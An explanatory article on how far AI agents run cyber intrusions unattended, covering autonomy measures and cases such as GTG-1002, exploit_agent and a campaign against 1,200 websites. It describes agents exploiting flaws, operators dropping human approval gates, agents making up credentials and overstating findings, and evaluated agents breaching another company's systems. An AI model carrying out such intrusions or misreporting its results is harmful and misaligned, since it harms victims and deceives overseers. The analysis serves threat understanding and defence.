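# AI agents in cyber operations: how far they run unattended and where people still supervise

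## What it means for an AI agent to run a cyber operation

A cyber operation is a planned effort to get into computer systems and act there. Most operations go through the same stages. First, somebody chooses a target, which may be one company or every machine on the internet that runs a certain outdated program. The intruder then surveys the target to learn which systems can be reached from outside and which look weak. The intruder gets in, often on a minor machine that holds nothing of value, and moves through the internal network towards the machines that matter. There, the intruder takes data, locks it for ransom, or breaks something. The process can be slow. In the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks taking security-clearance files.

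People have used language models for parts of cyber operations since 2023. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes how that use has changed. At first, security specialists mostly used the models to gather information and get advice during an attack. In 2024, connecting a model to other software became much easier, and systems that could act on their own multiplied. A much stronger generation of models followed around November 2025. People now disagree about how much of an operation still needs a person, and part of the disagreement is over terminology.

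### Agents, scaffolds and sessions

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the scaffold, gives it tools, keeps its records and passes it tasks. The scaffold presents the goal and the record so far, the model writes the next action, and the scaffold runs that action and adds the result to the record. This loop repeats until the agent reaches the goal or gives up, or until somebody stops it.

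The scaffold is usually ordinary software that behaves the same way every time, as Happe and colleagues explain, while the model's behavior varies, so two runs against the same target can take different routes. An operator can also replace the model without changing the scaffold. The makers of one research prototype reported a 16- to 25-fold improvement with models from late 2025, so any statement about what agents cannot do needs a date.

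A session is a live connection to a system together with the agent's record of what it has done there. A session is corrupted if the connection breaks or the record no longer matches the real state of the system, for example because defenders have closed an access route that the record still lists as open. The model knows only what the scaffold shows it about earlier steps, so a wrong record tends to produce a wrong next step. A false report, in which an agent claims a success or finding that does not exist, can do the same damage once it enters the record.

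Larger operations use several agents. A lead agent splits the goal into small jobs, hands each job to another agent, collects the results and decides what to do next. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group using this arrangement. The lead agent may never access the target directly, in which case all its information about the target comes from the other agents' reports.

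The operator is the person or group that directs the agents and sets their aims. Operators can build in decision gates, where the agents wait for a person to approve the next step. In a supervised operation, the agents do most of the work while a person sets aims, approves some steps or checks results. In an unattended operation, nobody takes part between the launch and the result. This includes the borderline case in which an operator names a target, starts the agents and comes back when they have finished, because the operator set the aim but nobody took part after the launch.

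### Automation and autonomy

Software that breaks into computers without a person directing it is much older than language models. On the evening of 2 November 1988, someone released a worm onto the internet, which then consisted of about 60,000 machines. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* defines a worm as a program that can run independently and can pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. The 1988 worm reached an estimated 3,000 to 6,000 machines without human help. But it could spread only to two makes of computer running one family of operating system, and it kept reinfecting machines until some failed completely. Less than twelve hours after its discovery, a group at Berkeley had worked out interim steps to halt it.

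The weakness was that the worm followed fixed rules, and giving a worm more rules helps less than one might expect. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that even a program with a large stock of attacks works through checks that its author wrote in advance. It generally cannot interpret ambiguous evidence or put together a new route from what it has seen along the way. An agent can do both. For example, if it finds an unfamiliar settings file, it may work out what the file is for and change its plan.

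The machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fall between the worm and the agent. They found and repaired flaws in software, and exploited flaws in their rivals' systems, without human supervision. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, a study from the US Army's cyber institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) point out that the machines could handle only the program formats and kinds of flaw that the contest specified, and that their methods did not carry over to varied software or unfamiliar networks.

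Researchers commonly distinguish automation from autonomy by whether a system adapts. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) defines automation as carrying out predefined tasks, and autonomy as adapting to situations that the system's designers never programmed. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025) also includes adaptive behaviour in the distinction, but adds the level of human intervention. However, adapting and working without people are separate properties. The 1988 worm had no human help and did not adapt, whereas an agent that needs permission before every stage adapts constantly, so the two cannot sensibly be ranked on a single scale.

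*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy only by human involvement, as the extent to which an agent's designers intend it to work without its user. Under this definition, autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. That distinction matters when interpreting evidence from real intrusions. If investigators find that agents had to wait for a person's decision before continuing, they learn how the operator wanted the agents to run, but the agents might have managed without that step. An operator can also leave agents unattended even if they accomplish very little.

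### Four measures under one word

In accounts of AI-run operations, "autonomous" refers to at least four different quantities. The most publicized is the share of the work that AI does, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the 2025 espionage campaign. That share depends on the unit of work. An agent can issue several commands a second, so counting commands will make almost any operation look automatic, while counting hours or distinct tasks will give a lower share.

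Another measure is the number of human decisions. For the same campaign, MSSP Alert's *Google*, a trade-press article, gives four to six per hacking attempt. Mayoral-Vilches grades security systems from Level 0 (a person working without tools) to Level 5 (no person needed under any conditions), and he holds that any human veto rules out Level 5, even a review afterwards. His example is XBOW, a commercial system for finding security flaws. Its maker advertised it as needing no human input, but the company's staff reviewed its findings before sending them to HackerOne, a platform that pays for reports of flaws. Mayoral-Vilches, who works for a robotics security firm and is developing his own system aimed at Level 4, counts that review as a human in the loop. That seems right for a buyer deciding whether to keep security staff, but the review would matter little to the victim of a real attack,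 because the machine would already have found the flaw and tried it.

Counting decisions also treats them all as equal. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI systems that keep computer services running, instead grades a system by the strongest action it takes without a new human decision. A system that only makes recommendations ranks lowest, regardless of the size of its model or the number of agents it contains. Applied to intrusions, this test would give more weight to one required human approval before data theft than to five during reconnaissance.

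Another measure of autonomy is how long an agent runs without a person. Mayoral-Vilches objects that running for hours on a single goal is not autonomy, and the objection is sound, because a fixed script can run for a month. Running time indicates autonomy only if the agent had choices to make during it.

The remaining measure is who chooses the target. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that people still set the targets even where AI carried out or coordinated the attack. This measure also has unclear cases, because an operator may name one company, a whole industry, or just a type of weakness, and leave the agents to find whoever has it.

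An invented case shows how much the four can differ. A thief uses AI agents to steal data from a freight company. The job takes 200 tasks, and the agents do 180 of them. The thief does the other 20: choosing the company, giving approval at three gates (before entry, before the agents move to the customer database, and before they copy anything out), and doing 16 chores, such as paying for servers before the launch and finding a buyer at the end. The agents work for 30 hours, and the longest they go without anyone checking on them is 11 hours. The thief then repeats the job with the gates switched off and everything else the same.

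| Measure | Three gates | No gates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI does | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 197 (91%) |
| Human decisions about the intrusion | 4 | 1 |
| Longest time without a person | 11 hours | 30 hours |
| Who chose the target | The thief | The thief |

With the gates in place, the operation is 90 percent autonomous on the first measure, the share of work, and fully supervised on the last. Switching the gates off leaves the operation unattended but changes the share of work by about one point. That share, the figure newspapers are most likely to print, is therefore a poor guide to whether anyone could have stepped in.

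Even careful writers switch between these meanings. Dotterrer and colleagues call the 2025 campaign the first documented autonomous cyber attack and, on the next page, describe it as having limited human intervention, which is consistent only if "autonomous" refers to the share of the work. The four measures also don't cover every aspect of autonomy. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) lists five dimensions, including the range of actions open to an agent and its ability to create further agents, and mostly avoids assigning a single level because the risk comes from combinations. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, notes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. These tests show what an agent could do if its operator left it alone, which is different from what an operator has actually left to it.

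### Who the operators are

How much supervision an operator wants depends partly on the consequences of a mistake. The operators Anthropic caught using its models for intrusions included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, and individuals with political motives.

Criminals probably lose the least when an agent makes mistakes. If a session breaks or a stolen password doesn't work, the thief has wasted some computing time and can try another company. Single failures matter even less when the theft is large. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, and agents did nearly all of the work. An irreversible error hurts these criminals mainly when it exposes the intrusion or destroys the data they planned to sell.

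States have more at stake. A spy who hopes to read a ministry's mail for a year loses that access if an agent attracts too much attention. States also risk escalation. Decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to a serious crisis, in part because human operators could pause, redirect or abort an operation, according to an article in Just Security. An agent that spreads beyond its intended scope, or that the other side mistakes for an attack on its nuclear command systems, could start a crisis before anyone has explained what happened. The article forecasts "highly autonomous cyber-capable agents" that would run entire campaigns at the level of the best state hackers, and predicts that states will want them despite these risks.

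Authorised security testers, or penetration testers, break into systems at the owner's request, and the owner's consent covers only certain systems. If a tester's agent enters a neighbouring company's network, the tester has attacked a company that never consented. On the principle that Happe and colleagues borrow from the law of agency, responsibility for foreseeable actions stays with the person who delegated them. A decision gate lets a well-meaning operator catch such an accident before it happens. It offers no protection against a criminal, who simply approves the attack, so gates in a criminal operation are better understood as quality control.

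Testers and AI developers also run agents on a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attack or defence, where wrecking a machine does almost no harm. Defenders of real networks decide which operators to prepare for by using a threat model, a set of explicit assumptions about who may attack, with what means, at what cost and how fast. Anthropic reports that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it.

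### Three positions

Observers of real operations have drawn three conclusions about the role people still play. The first is that people must still supervise, because someone has to check when agents claim successes that never happened. Anthropic in 2025 called this problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The second is that unattended attacks have already begun. In November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe to be the first entire attack run by AI without human involvement, as Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The third is that full autonomy matters less than the number of agents one person can direct, because an operator who only picks the targets and reviews the results can already do the work of a team.

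## The case that people must still supervise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, is the main statement of this position. It is a review of the evidence by independent experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its chapter on cyberattacks concludes that AI was automating more and more parts of an attack but could not yet carry out a whole attack alone, because AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences". In the studies it cites, agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done, and could not recover from simple errors until a person stepped in. The chapter adds that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world.

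This verdict combines two claims: that agents cannot reliably carry out attacks unattended, and that no reported attack has run that way. A single report of an unattended attack could overturn the second claim. The first is harder to overturn, because an agent can succeed once and still be unreliable.

The verdict could hold even if AI systems were technically skilled. The news site TechInformed contrasted it with the results of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, where the competing systems found 54 of 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in software, and repaired 43. But skill on single tasks was uneven. The Safety Report mentions an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent of a hacking contest for high-school students but solved no problems in a professional one. Most tests also measured isolated skills, so a high score was weak evidence that a system could run a whole operation.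 In practice, according to the report, people supplied the strategy, split the operation into manageable jobs and intervened after errors.

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, told TechInformed that the lack of fully autonomous attacks "doesn't remove the risk", because attackers already use AI to find and exploit weaknesses with less expertise than they used to need.

### The argument in three premises

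The argument for supervision can be set out like this:

1. Whoever runs a long operation needs accurate knowledge of its state, such as which machines they control and which stolen passwords work.
2. Agents lose that knowledge or misstate it, often enough to ruin a long operation if nobody corrects them.
3. So far, only people have caught these errors.

If all three hold, a long operation still needs a person.

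An agent's need for supervision depends partly on how many stages the operation has. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each stage right 95 percent of the time and that any uncorrected error makes the operation fail. A 20-stage operation would then succeed about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). At 99 percent per stage, it would succeed about 82 percent of the time, so a fairly small improvement in the models could remove much of the need for a person. The need also depends on the operator's aims. At 95 percent per stage, a spy who needs access to one particular ministry would fail nearly two times in three, but a thief who tries 30 companies can expect to rob about 11 of them.

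The first premise is hard to dispute for an operation with a definite goal. The 1988 worm spread to thousands of machines with almost no information about its progress, but it wasn't designed to find anything. Laboratory studies and real intrusions support the second premise, while the evidence for the third comes largely from one campaign.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of its model Claude and traced it to a group it labelled GTG-1002. The company concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and informed victims and the authorities. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.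 Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded, and made the campaign public on 13 November.

The operators had built a scaffold that ran groups of Claude agents. A person entered a target, and the agents surveyed it without further guidance. They often worked on several targets at once, with a separate record for each. In one successful intrusion, they mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the most valuable systems. They also looked for weaknesses, worked out how to exploit them, and wrote up their findings for a person to review.

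People then approved three steps: the move from reconnaissance to active exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into the network, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. Anthropic's public summary estimates that people made four to six decisions per campaign, and the choice of target and these three approvals make up four of them. Anthropic doesn't list any others, but its full report says people also authorised access to particularly sensitive systems.

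The full report gives times for two parts of the work, which it presents as examples and not as averages:

| Part of the operation | AI work | Human work | What the person approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Going ahead with the exploitation |
| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take out |

In the database example, the person gave approval at the end. By then the agents had logged in with stolen credentials, created an account the group could use to return, downloaded the results and sorted them by intelligence value. The person controlled what the group finally took, but most of the actions that could have alerted the victim came before the approval.

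Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. It put the human share at 10 to 20 percent of the total effort. In the two timed examples, human review took 1 to 14 percent of the total time, depending on which ends of the ranges one uses. The overall estimate therefore probably includes human work beyond these reviews, or measures effort in some unit other than time. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation.

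Anthropic first announced that the agents made thousands of requests per second at the campaign's peak, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* gives the uncorrected rate, but it is careful about autonomy, saying that people monitored the agents, reviewed their work for accuracy and redirected them.

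### Why Anthropic thought people were necessary

Claude frequently overstated its findings during the campaign and occasionally made up data. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. According to Anthropic, the operators therefore had to check every claimed result carefully. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, draws the same conclusion in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*. It says this checking slowed the campaign and was, "for now", one of the practical barriers to an operation without people.

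Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described the human part in more detail in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein said the hardest part was building the scaffold, which people did before any attack began. An operator could then enter a target and click a button, but a person had to review what the agents found before the agents tested it for weaknesses. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, and added that "you still need a human operator".

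Klein also mentioned that the group mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared to do nothing during a Chinese holiday. Anthropic used these hours as minor evidence of where the group came from. They are also some of the better evidence that the group depended on people, because an operator who could safely leave agents running would have had an obvious reason to run them overnight and on days off. This evidence is limited, though, since the group may have preferred to have someone at the desk, or may have wanted its traffic to look like ordinary office work.

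### Where the evidence is thin

The GTG-1002 campaign supports only half of the second premise. The agents misstated what they had achieved, but Anthropic does not report that they lost track of the operation, which is the failure the Safety Report emphasises. The scaffold kept the state of each attack, and the agents resumed work across sessions over several days without a person having to reconstruct their progress. The evidence that agents lose track comes from research settings.

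The third premise has a different problem. Anthropic writes that the operators had to check all results carefully, yet in its own example a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing hours of AI work. That is enough time to read a summary and notice something implausible, but hardly enough to retest everything in it. Either the operators did much of their checking outside these reviews, or they accepted many claims unchecked. The agents also did some of the checking, by trying the stolen credentials and working out what each one opened. Anthropic doesn't say how many false reports the operators caught, how many they missed, or how many would have ruined an intrusion.

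The low success rate doesn't establish whether people must still supervise the agents either. Most of the roughly 30 targets seem to have avoided compromise, but that could be because the agents made errors, the defenders were competent, or Anthropic closed the accounts. The gates don't establish it either, because nobody has reported whether the operators ever tried to work without them, or what happened if they did.

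### Objections from outside researchers

Some researchers doubted that AI had done as much as Anthropic estimated. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called the campaign "a hybrid model" and questioned the 90 percent figure. She argued that linking the complex stages of an attack without human validation remains difficult, and that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many details convincing, including the need to correct false findings and the small number of victims, but thought the account was probably overstated.

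If these critics are right, people did more of the work, which strengthens the case for supervision. But Mitrokotsa's doubt is not independent evidence for that case. She doubts the figure partly because she already accepts the disputed claim that agents struggle to link stages without people.

TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* repeats a remark by Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to "jump through hoops that nobody else can" when other users get refusals, flattery and nonsense. But a state-sponsored group that has spent months on a custom scaffold is not an ordinary user, and it needed the agents to succeed against only a few of its 30 targets.

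Others accepted that the agents had done much of the work but disagreed about whether it was new. Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security firm Sophos, thought an AI agent had replaced the person who would normally run existing tools, so defenders faced nothing new but had much less time to notice an attack. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and NYU, called the attacks themselves trivial and thought the new part was how far the AI directed them. Neither point counts against autonomy, since an agent can use old tools without supervision.

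Other critics objected to the published evidence. Anthropic's report contained no indicators of compromise, traces such as server addresses or file fingerprints that let other defenders look for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that the report therefore gave defenders nothing they could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who found that outsiders could verify very little of the account. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, and did not want to release them to the public.

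That reply addresses Beaumont's criticism better than it addresses doubts about the autonomy figure. Indicators such as server addresses can confirm that an intrusion took place, but not whether a person or an agent chose the next step. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders still did not know where the model had made things up, how often people had to intervene, or how reliable the results were. Klein's description of the reviews partly answers these questions, but Anthropic has published no log or count that would let others check it. The public catalogue of attacks kept by MITRE, a US non-profit, lists the campaign as having "minimal human involvement", but the entry follows Anthropic's account closely and adds no independent evidence.

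Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence, according to The Stack. Anthropic does have an interest in how the public sees its models, as did Meta. But a company that wanted only to exaggerate its model's power had little reason to announce that the model invented credentials. That makes the admission of false reports more credible than the 80 to 90 percent figure, and the case for supervision depends on that admission.

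Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised another doubt about how far the case generalises. Chinese state hackers have their own models, so it was odd that they chose an American one whose maker was likely to catch them. Saade suggested they may have wanted the publicity. If so, GTG-1002 is a poor guide to how states supervise agents in operations they intend to keep secret.

### The position after autumn 2026

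The Safety Report's verdict dates from February 2026, and no update appears to have followed it. Two interim updates came earlier, and the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025) dates the later one to 25 November 2025. The report's discussion of automated attacks relies on GTG-1002 as the leading real case, so it reflects little experience with the stronger models that arrived around the same time.

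Google reported an attack run entirely by AI in November 2026, so the claim that no such attack is on record no longer holds. If Google's analysis is correct, the claim that AI cannot carry out a whole attack alone is also wrong.

The claim about reliability still stands, because one successful attack does not show how many similar attempts failed, and nobody has published a success rate for unattended attacks on real targets. The attack that Google described also left conspicuous traces, as Otto reports, and gave up stealth for speed. A thief may accept that trade, but a spy who needs lasting access probably can't, so having a person check the agents' work is still likely to be worth the delay for the spy. The position is now about which operations benefit from supervision, and it no longer implies that defenders can count on a person being involved.

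It is less clear who holds the position now. Neither Anthropic nor the Safety Report appears to have restated the stronger version of it since Google's announcement. Anthropic's 2026 finding that people still set the targets is compatible with unattended attacks.

Bengio co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly. Its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) examines a breach that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel found that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people can reliably keep agents under control, particularly as agents become harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity. While the Safety Report had described agents that needed people to rescue them from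 simple errors, the panel is concerned that people may be unable to stop agents that no longer need such help.

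## The case that unattended attacks have begun

One genuine case would prove that unattended attacks have begun, even if the agents usually fail and the operator did a lot of work before the launch.

Unattended attacks are hard to identify because a victim mostly sees commands arriving, and an agent can send the same commands as a person at a keyboard. The best evidence therefore comes from the attackers' own machines. In autumn 2026, investigators reported on two sets of these machines, which the operators had carelessly left exposed to the internet.

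### Google's change of assessment

Google's threat analysts came to this position in stages. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, describes the first time they found an attacker with a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about) that they believed AI had helped develop. A person was still planning the attack and intended to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks it may have prevented this.

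By September, the analysts were describing agents that did much more. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* summarises a campaign in which a criminal, apparently after money, used agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. The agents handled technical problems without an operator. But Google said in the same report that it had not observed any fully autonomous attack pipeline in use against real targets (Riley, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, 2026).

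Accounts of the September campaign differ on whether the agents carried out the break-in, which may explain Google's caution. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems before putting the agents together. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* credits the agents with the break-in as well. If SiliconANGLE is right, a person was working in the middle of the operation, so it was not unattended, however little that person did afterwards.

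Google changed its assessment on 16 November in a report called *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*. Its analysts had found a system, which they named exploit_agent, that attacked real websites with no human in the loop. The September report covered activity from April to June, so the two assessments are further apart in time than their publication dates.

### What exploit_agent did

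exploit_agent monitored published fixes to widely used web software, worked out what each one revealed about the flaw it repaired, then wrote an attack and launched it without a person. Websites that have not yet installed a fix still have the flaw, which leaves them open to attack. Otto reports that the system combined several agents, some using leading commercial models and others using models that ran on privately controlled machines.

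The analysts found the system on a server that also held data from victims. Google attributes it to Russian speakers because comments in its code were in Russian, but did not name a group or a state.

This kind of attack suits agents that work alone. The agent doesn't have to search a whole program for a flaw that may not exist, because the fix shows there is one and gives a good idea of where to look. According to Riley, Google believes that attackers may find this more efficient than hunting for unknown flaws, since there is limited material to examine.

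The race to exploit a newly disclosed flaw also gives operators a reason to remove human approval steps. Attackers lose a possible victim each time a website installs the fix, so waiting for approval can leave them with fewer targets. Riley describes how quickly this can happen with two flaws in a print-management program. Security researchers used language models to produce working attacks within a day of the flaws' disclosure. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably also used language models began to hit hundreds of organisations, and in one of them the intruder gained control of the whole network within minutes. The GTG-1002 operators kept office hours, so they would have been badly placed to compete in such a race.

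The case for supervision assumes that only people have caught agents' errors. But the target's response could have revealed some of exploit_agent's errors, because an attack on a website either gets in or fails. Developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 21 October, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. According to Otto, most did not work and AI had probably written them. A person would need a lot of time to review them all, while a system could try each one using little computing power. Neither Otto nor Riley explains how exploit_agent dealt with its own failures, so this is only a plausible account of how it managed without a reviewer. It is also less plausible once an agent is inside and has to judge whether a document matters or whether it has reached the right database.

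### How much of the attack ran without people

Press accounts of exploit_agent differ over how much it did. Otto's report opens with an attack run "end-to-end" by AI, with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. Information Age's headline, *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), is broader still. Otto later quotes Google making a narrower claim, that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" with nobody taking part. Riley's headline stays close to Google's wording, as does Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026). But Google may have encouraged the broader reading, since the quoted phrase in Free Press Journal's headline, *Google Says 'Era Of Autonomous Attacks Has Arrived'* (2026), is the company's own.

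The difference matters because finding and exploiting a flaw only gets an intruder in. The intruder usually then explores the network and takes something, and GTG-1002's operators had placed two of their three approvals at these stages. The server did hold material for the later stages, including programs for exploring a network from inside, guessing passwords and keeping access to a website. It also held victims' data, so a person or an agent had gone further than the first entry.

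This could have happened in at least three ways. The agents may have run the later stages themselves, which is how Otto's opening reads. A person may have taken over once the agents had broken in, so that only the first half of the operation was unattended. Or the programs may have run automatically after each break-in, following fixed rules as the 1988 worm did. The whole operation would then have been unattended, but AI would not have run all of it. Google's quoted wording is compatible with all three.

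"No human input" is wrong on any of these readings. A comment in the settings marks where the installer should enter the access keys for the AI services, so the designers expected a person to set the system up before the launch.

It is also unclear who chose the targets. The victims' data pointed mainly to French websites in media, entertainment and education, which Riley takes as a sign of the operator's interests. That seems reasonable, because popular web software is used worldwide and a system that attacked every unpatched site would be unlikely to end up with mostly French ones. But the server may have held only part of the results. The operator could have given the agents a list of sites, or just a country in which to find them.

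Otto and Riley also don't say how many attempts or victims there were, so exploit_agent can show that such an attack is possible but not how often one works. A campaign that became public four weeks earlier is better evidence of the success rate.

### The campaign against 1,200 websites

On 25 September 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker began using AI agents to attack online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. By the middle of October, the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and had succeeded with those of more than 100 companies. The victims included the farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins. The main account is Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a report by the news agency Reuters.

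Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, discovered the campaign while looking for exposed control panels of a freely available platform for coordinating AI agents. Beginning around 2 October, he found about two dozen panels that hackers were using, and could watch the agents working in real time. One of the other hackers had stolen a large amount of credit card data, and another was trying to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Reuters then went through the Chinese-speaking hacker's records and identified the victims, whom Fagerland had not named.

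Fagerland concluded that commercially available agents could carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. One case impressed him. The agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they looked for other systems connected with the company, chose one, and after hours of trial and error reported that they had got in. These agents apparently recovered from a dead end, whereas the Safety Report had described agents that needed rescuing from simple errors.

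#### What the person did

Before the launch, the hacker wrote instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters outlining the preferred methods of intrusion. The hacker also paid for the AI services, which appear to have been DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites* (2026) adds that the operator of this platform defines the objective, and the agents then investigate, record what they find and choose their next actions. So somebody decided that the agents should attack online shops in four countries. It is unclear whether the hacker listed the 1,200 sites individually or used software to collect them.

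Accounts differ on how much the hacker did after the launch. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, writes that the hacker had no additional work to do, although the article's summary calls hackers "AI agent babysitters", a job that would involve some supervision. Reuters says the hacker did "almost none of the work", and Radar Digital writes of "little human intervention". None of them mentions a decision gate or any specific decision the hacker made during an intrusion.

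Theaampaign's size alone does not show that it ran unattended. A hacker working eight hours a day for the three weeks would have had 168 hours, or about eight minutes for each of the 1,200 sites. GTG-1002's reviews before an exploitation took two to ten minutes, so one diligent person could just about have done one for every site. A hacker who looked only at the 100 or so successes would have had more than an hour and a half for each.

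The timing is more revealing, because a successful break-in took around 23 hours on average. Unless the agents paused, they must have kept working while the hacker slept. GTG-1002's operators apparently never let their agents do that. The hacker could still have checked on the agents during the day, and NorForge's figures include some attempts that somebody or something interrupted. The control panel records would presumably show new instructions to the agents, but not necessarily a person trying a stolen password in another program. Fagerland's conclusion is therefore well supported for the break-ins but less certain for whatever the hacker did with the access.

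#### What the agents achieved

NorForge estimated that about 10 percent of attempts succeeded, which fits the figures of more than 100 companies and more than 1,200 sites. This is the closest thing to a published success rate for unattended attacks on real targets, but it is rough. Radar Digital reports that the groups NorForge watched used different criteria for when an operation was complete.

If an operation has 20 stages and nobody corrects the agent, a 10 percent success rate corresponds to getting each stage right about 89 percent of the time (0.89^20 is roughly 0.1). The agents could be considerably more reliable than this, because many of these websites may have had no weakness that anyone could have exploited in a day. NorForge's estimate of about $50 per successful breach suggests that the failures cost the hacker little.

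There is little doubt that agents broke into real companies, but the figure of 100 successes may include false reports. It comes largely from the agents' own records, and Anthropic found in 2025 that agents overstated what they had achieved. NorForge directly confirmed some of the break-ins, including cases where the agents had left a way to return to the server. Several victims also responded to Reuters. SharkNinja confirmed that the hacker had got into a separate site with product-support information, and two smaller businesses acknowledged a compromise. Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. Cummins was still investigating a possible attack on a supplier-run site. The other victims in the records did not reply.

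The exposed panels contained hundreds of passwords, keys and other secrets, but an automated checking tool classed only 11 percent of them as valid. The agents didn't necessarily invent the rest, since a genuine password can expire and a checking tool can miss one that works. A thief who wanted to use or sell the collection would still have to pick out the useful secrets or build another system to do it.

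Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. The agents completed the attack if its aim was only to gain access to websites, but if the aim was to steal from the shops or their customers, the published record does not follow the attack to its end. It stops at about the same point as the record of exploit_agent.

### How the two cases support each other

Google and NorForge worked from different evidence. The attackers they described spoke different languages and used different methods. exploit_agent started from a software fix and looked for websites that lacked it, while the other hacker's agents started from a website and looked for any way in. Someone who doubts one account can still accept the other, and only one has to be right for unattended attacks to have begun.

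Suppose a sceptic thinks each account is 70 percent likely to be right that nobody took part between the launch and the break-in. If the two accounts are independent, the chance that at least one is right is 91 percent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). They aren't fully independent, because both assume that any human involvement would have left signs on the attacker's machines. Both companies also sell security services and gain from attention to new threats. Still, the sceptic would have to find another explanation for two sets of records, one of which Reuters checked.

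The more serious doubt is about how far an intrusion must go to count as an attack. If gaining access to a system is enough, unattended attacks have almost certainly begun. If the operator must also have stolen data, collected a ransom or caused damage, exploit_agent, whose server held victims' data, probably still qualifies, but this is not proven.

### Cases with weaker evidence

Agents have also done much of the work in the later stages of attacks. In an attack called JadePuffer, a single hacker used agents to automate most of a ransomware operation, in which the attacker demands payment from the victim. The agents wrote the exploit code, stole data and negotiated with the victim, according to Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). These tasks cover more of an operation than Google describes for exploit_agent. But the operation was not fully automated, and the hacker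 may have made decisions partway through, in which case the attack was supervised.

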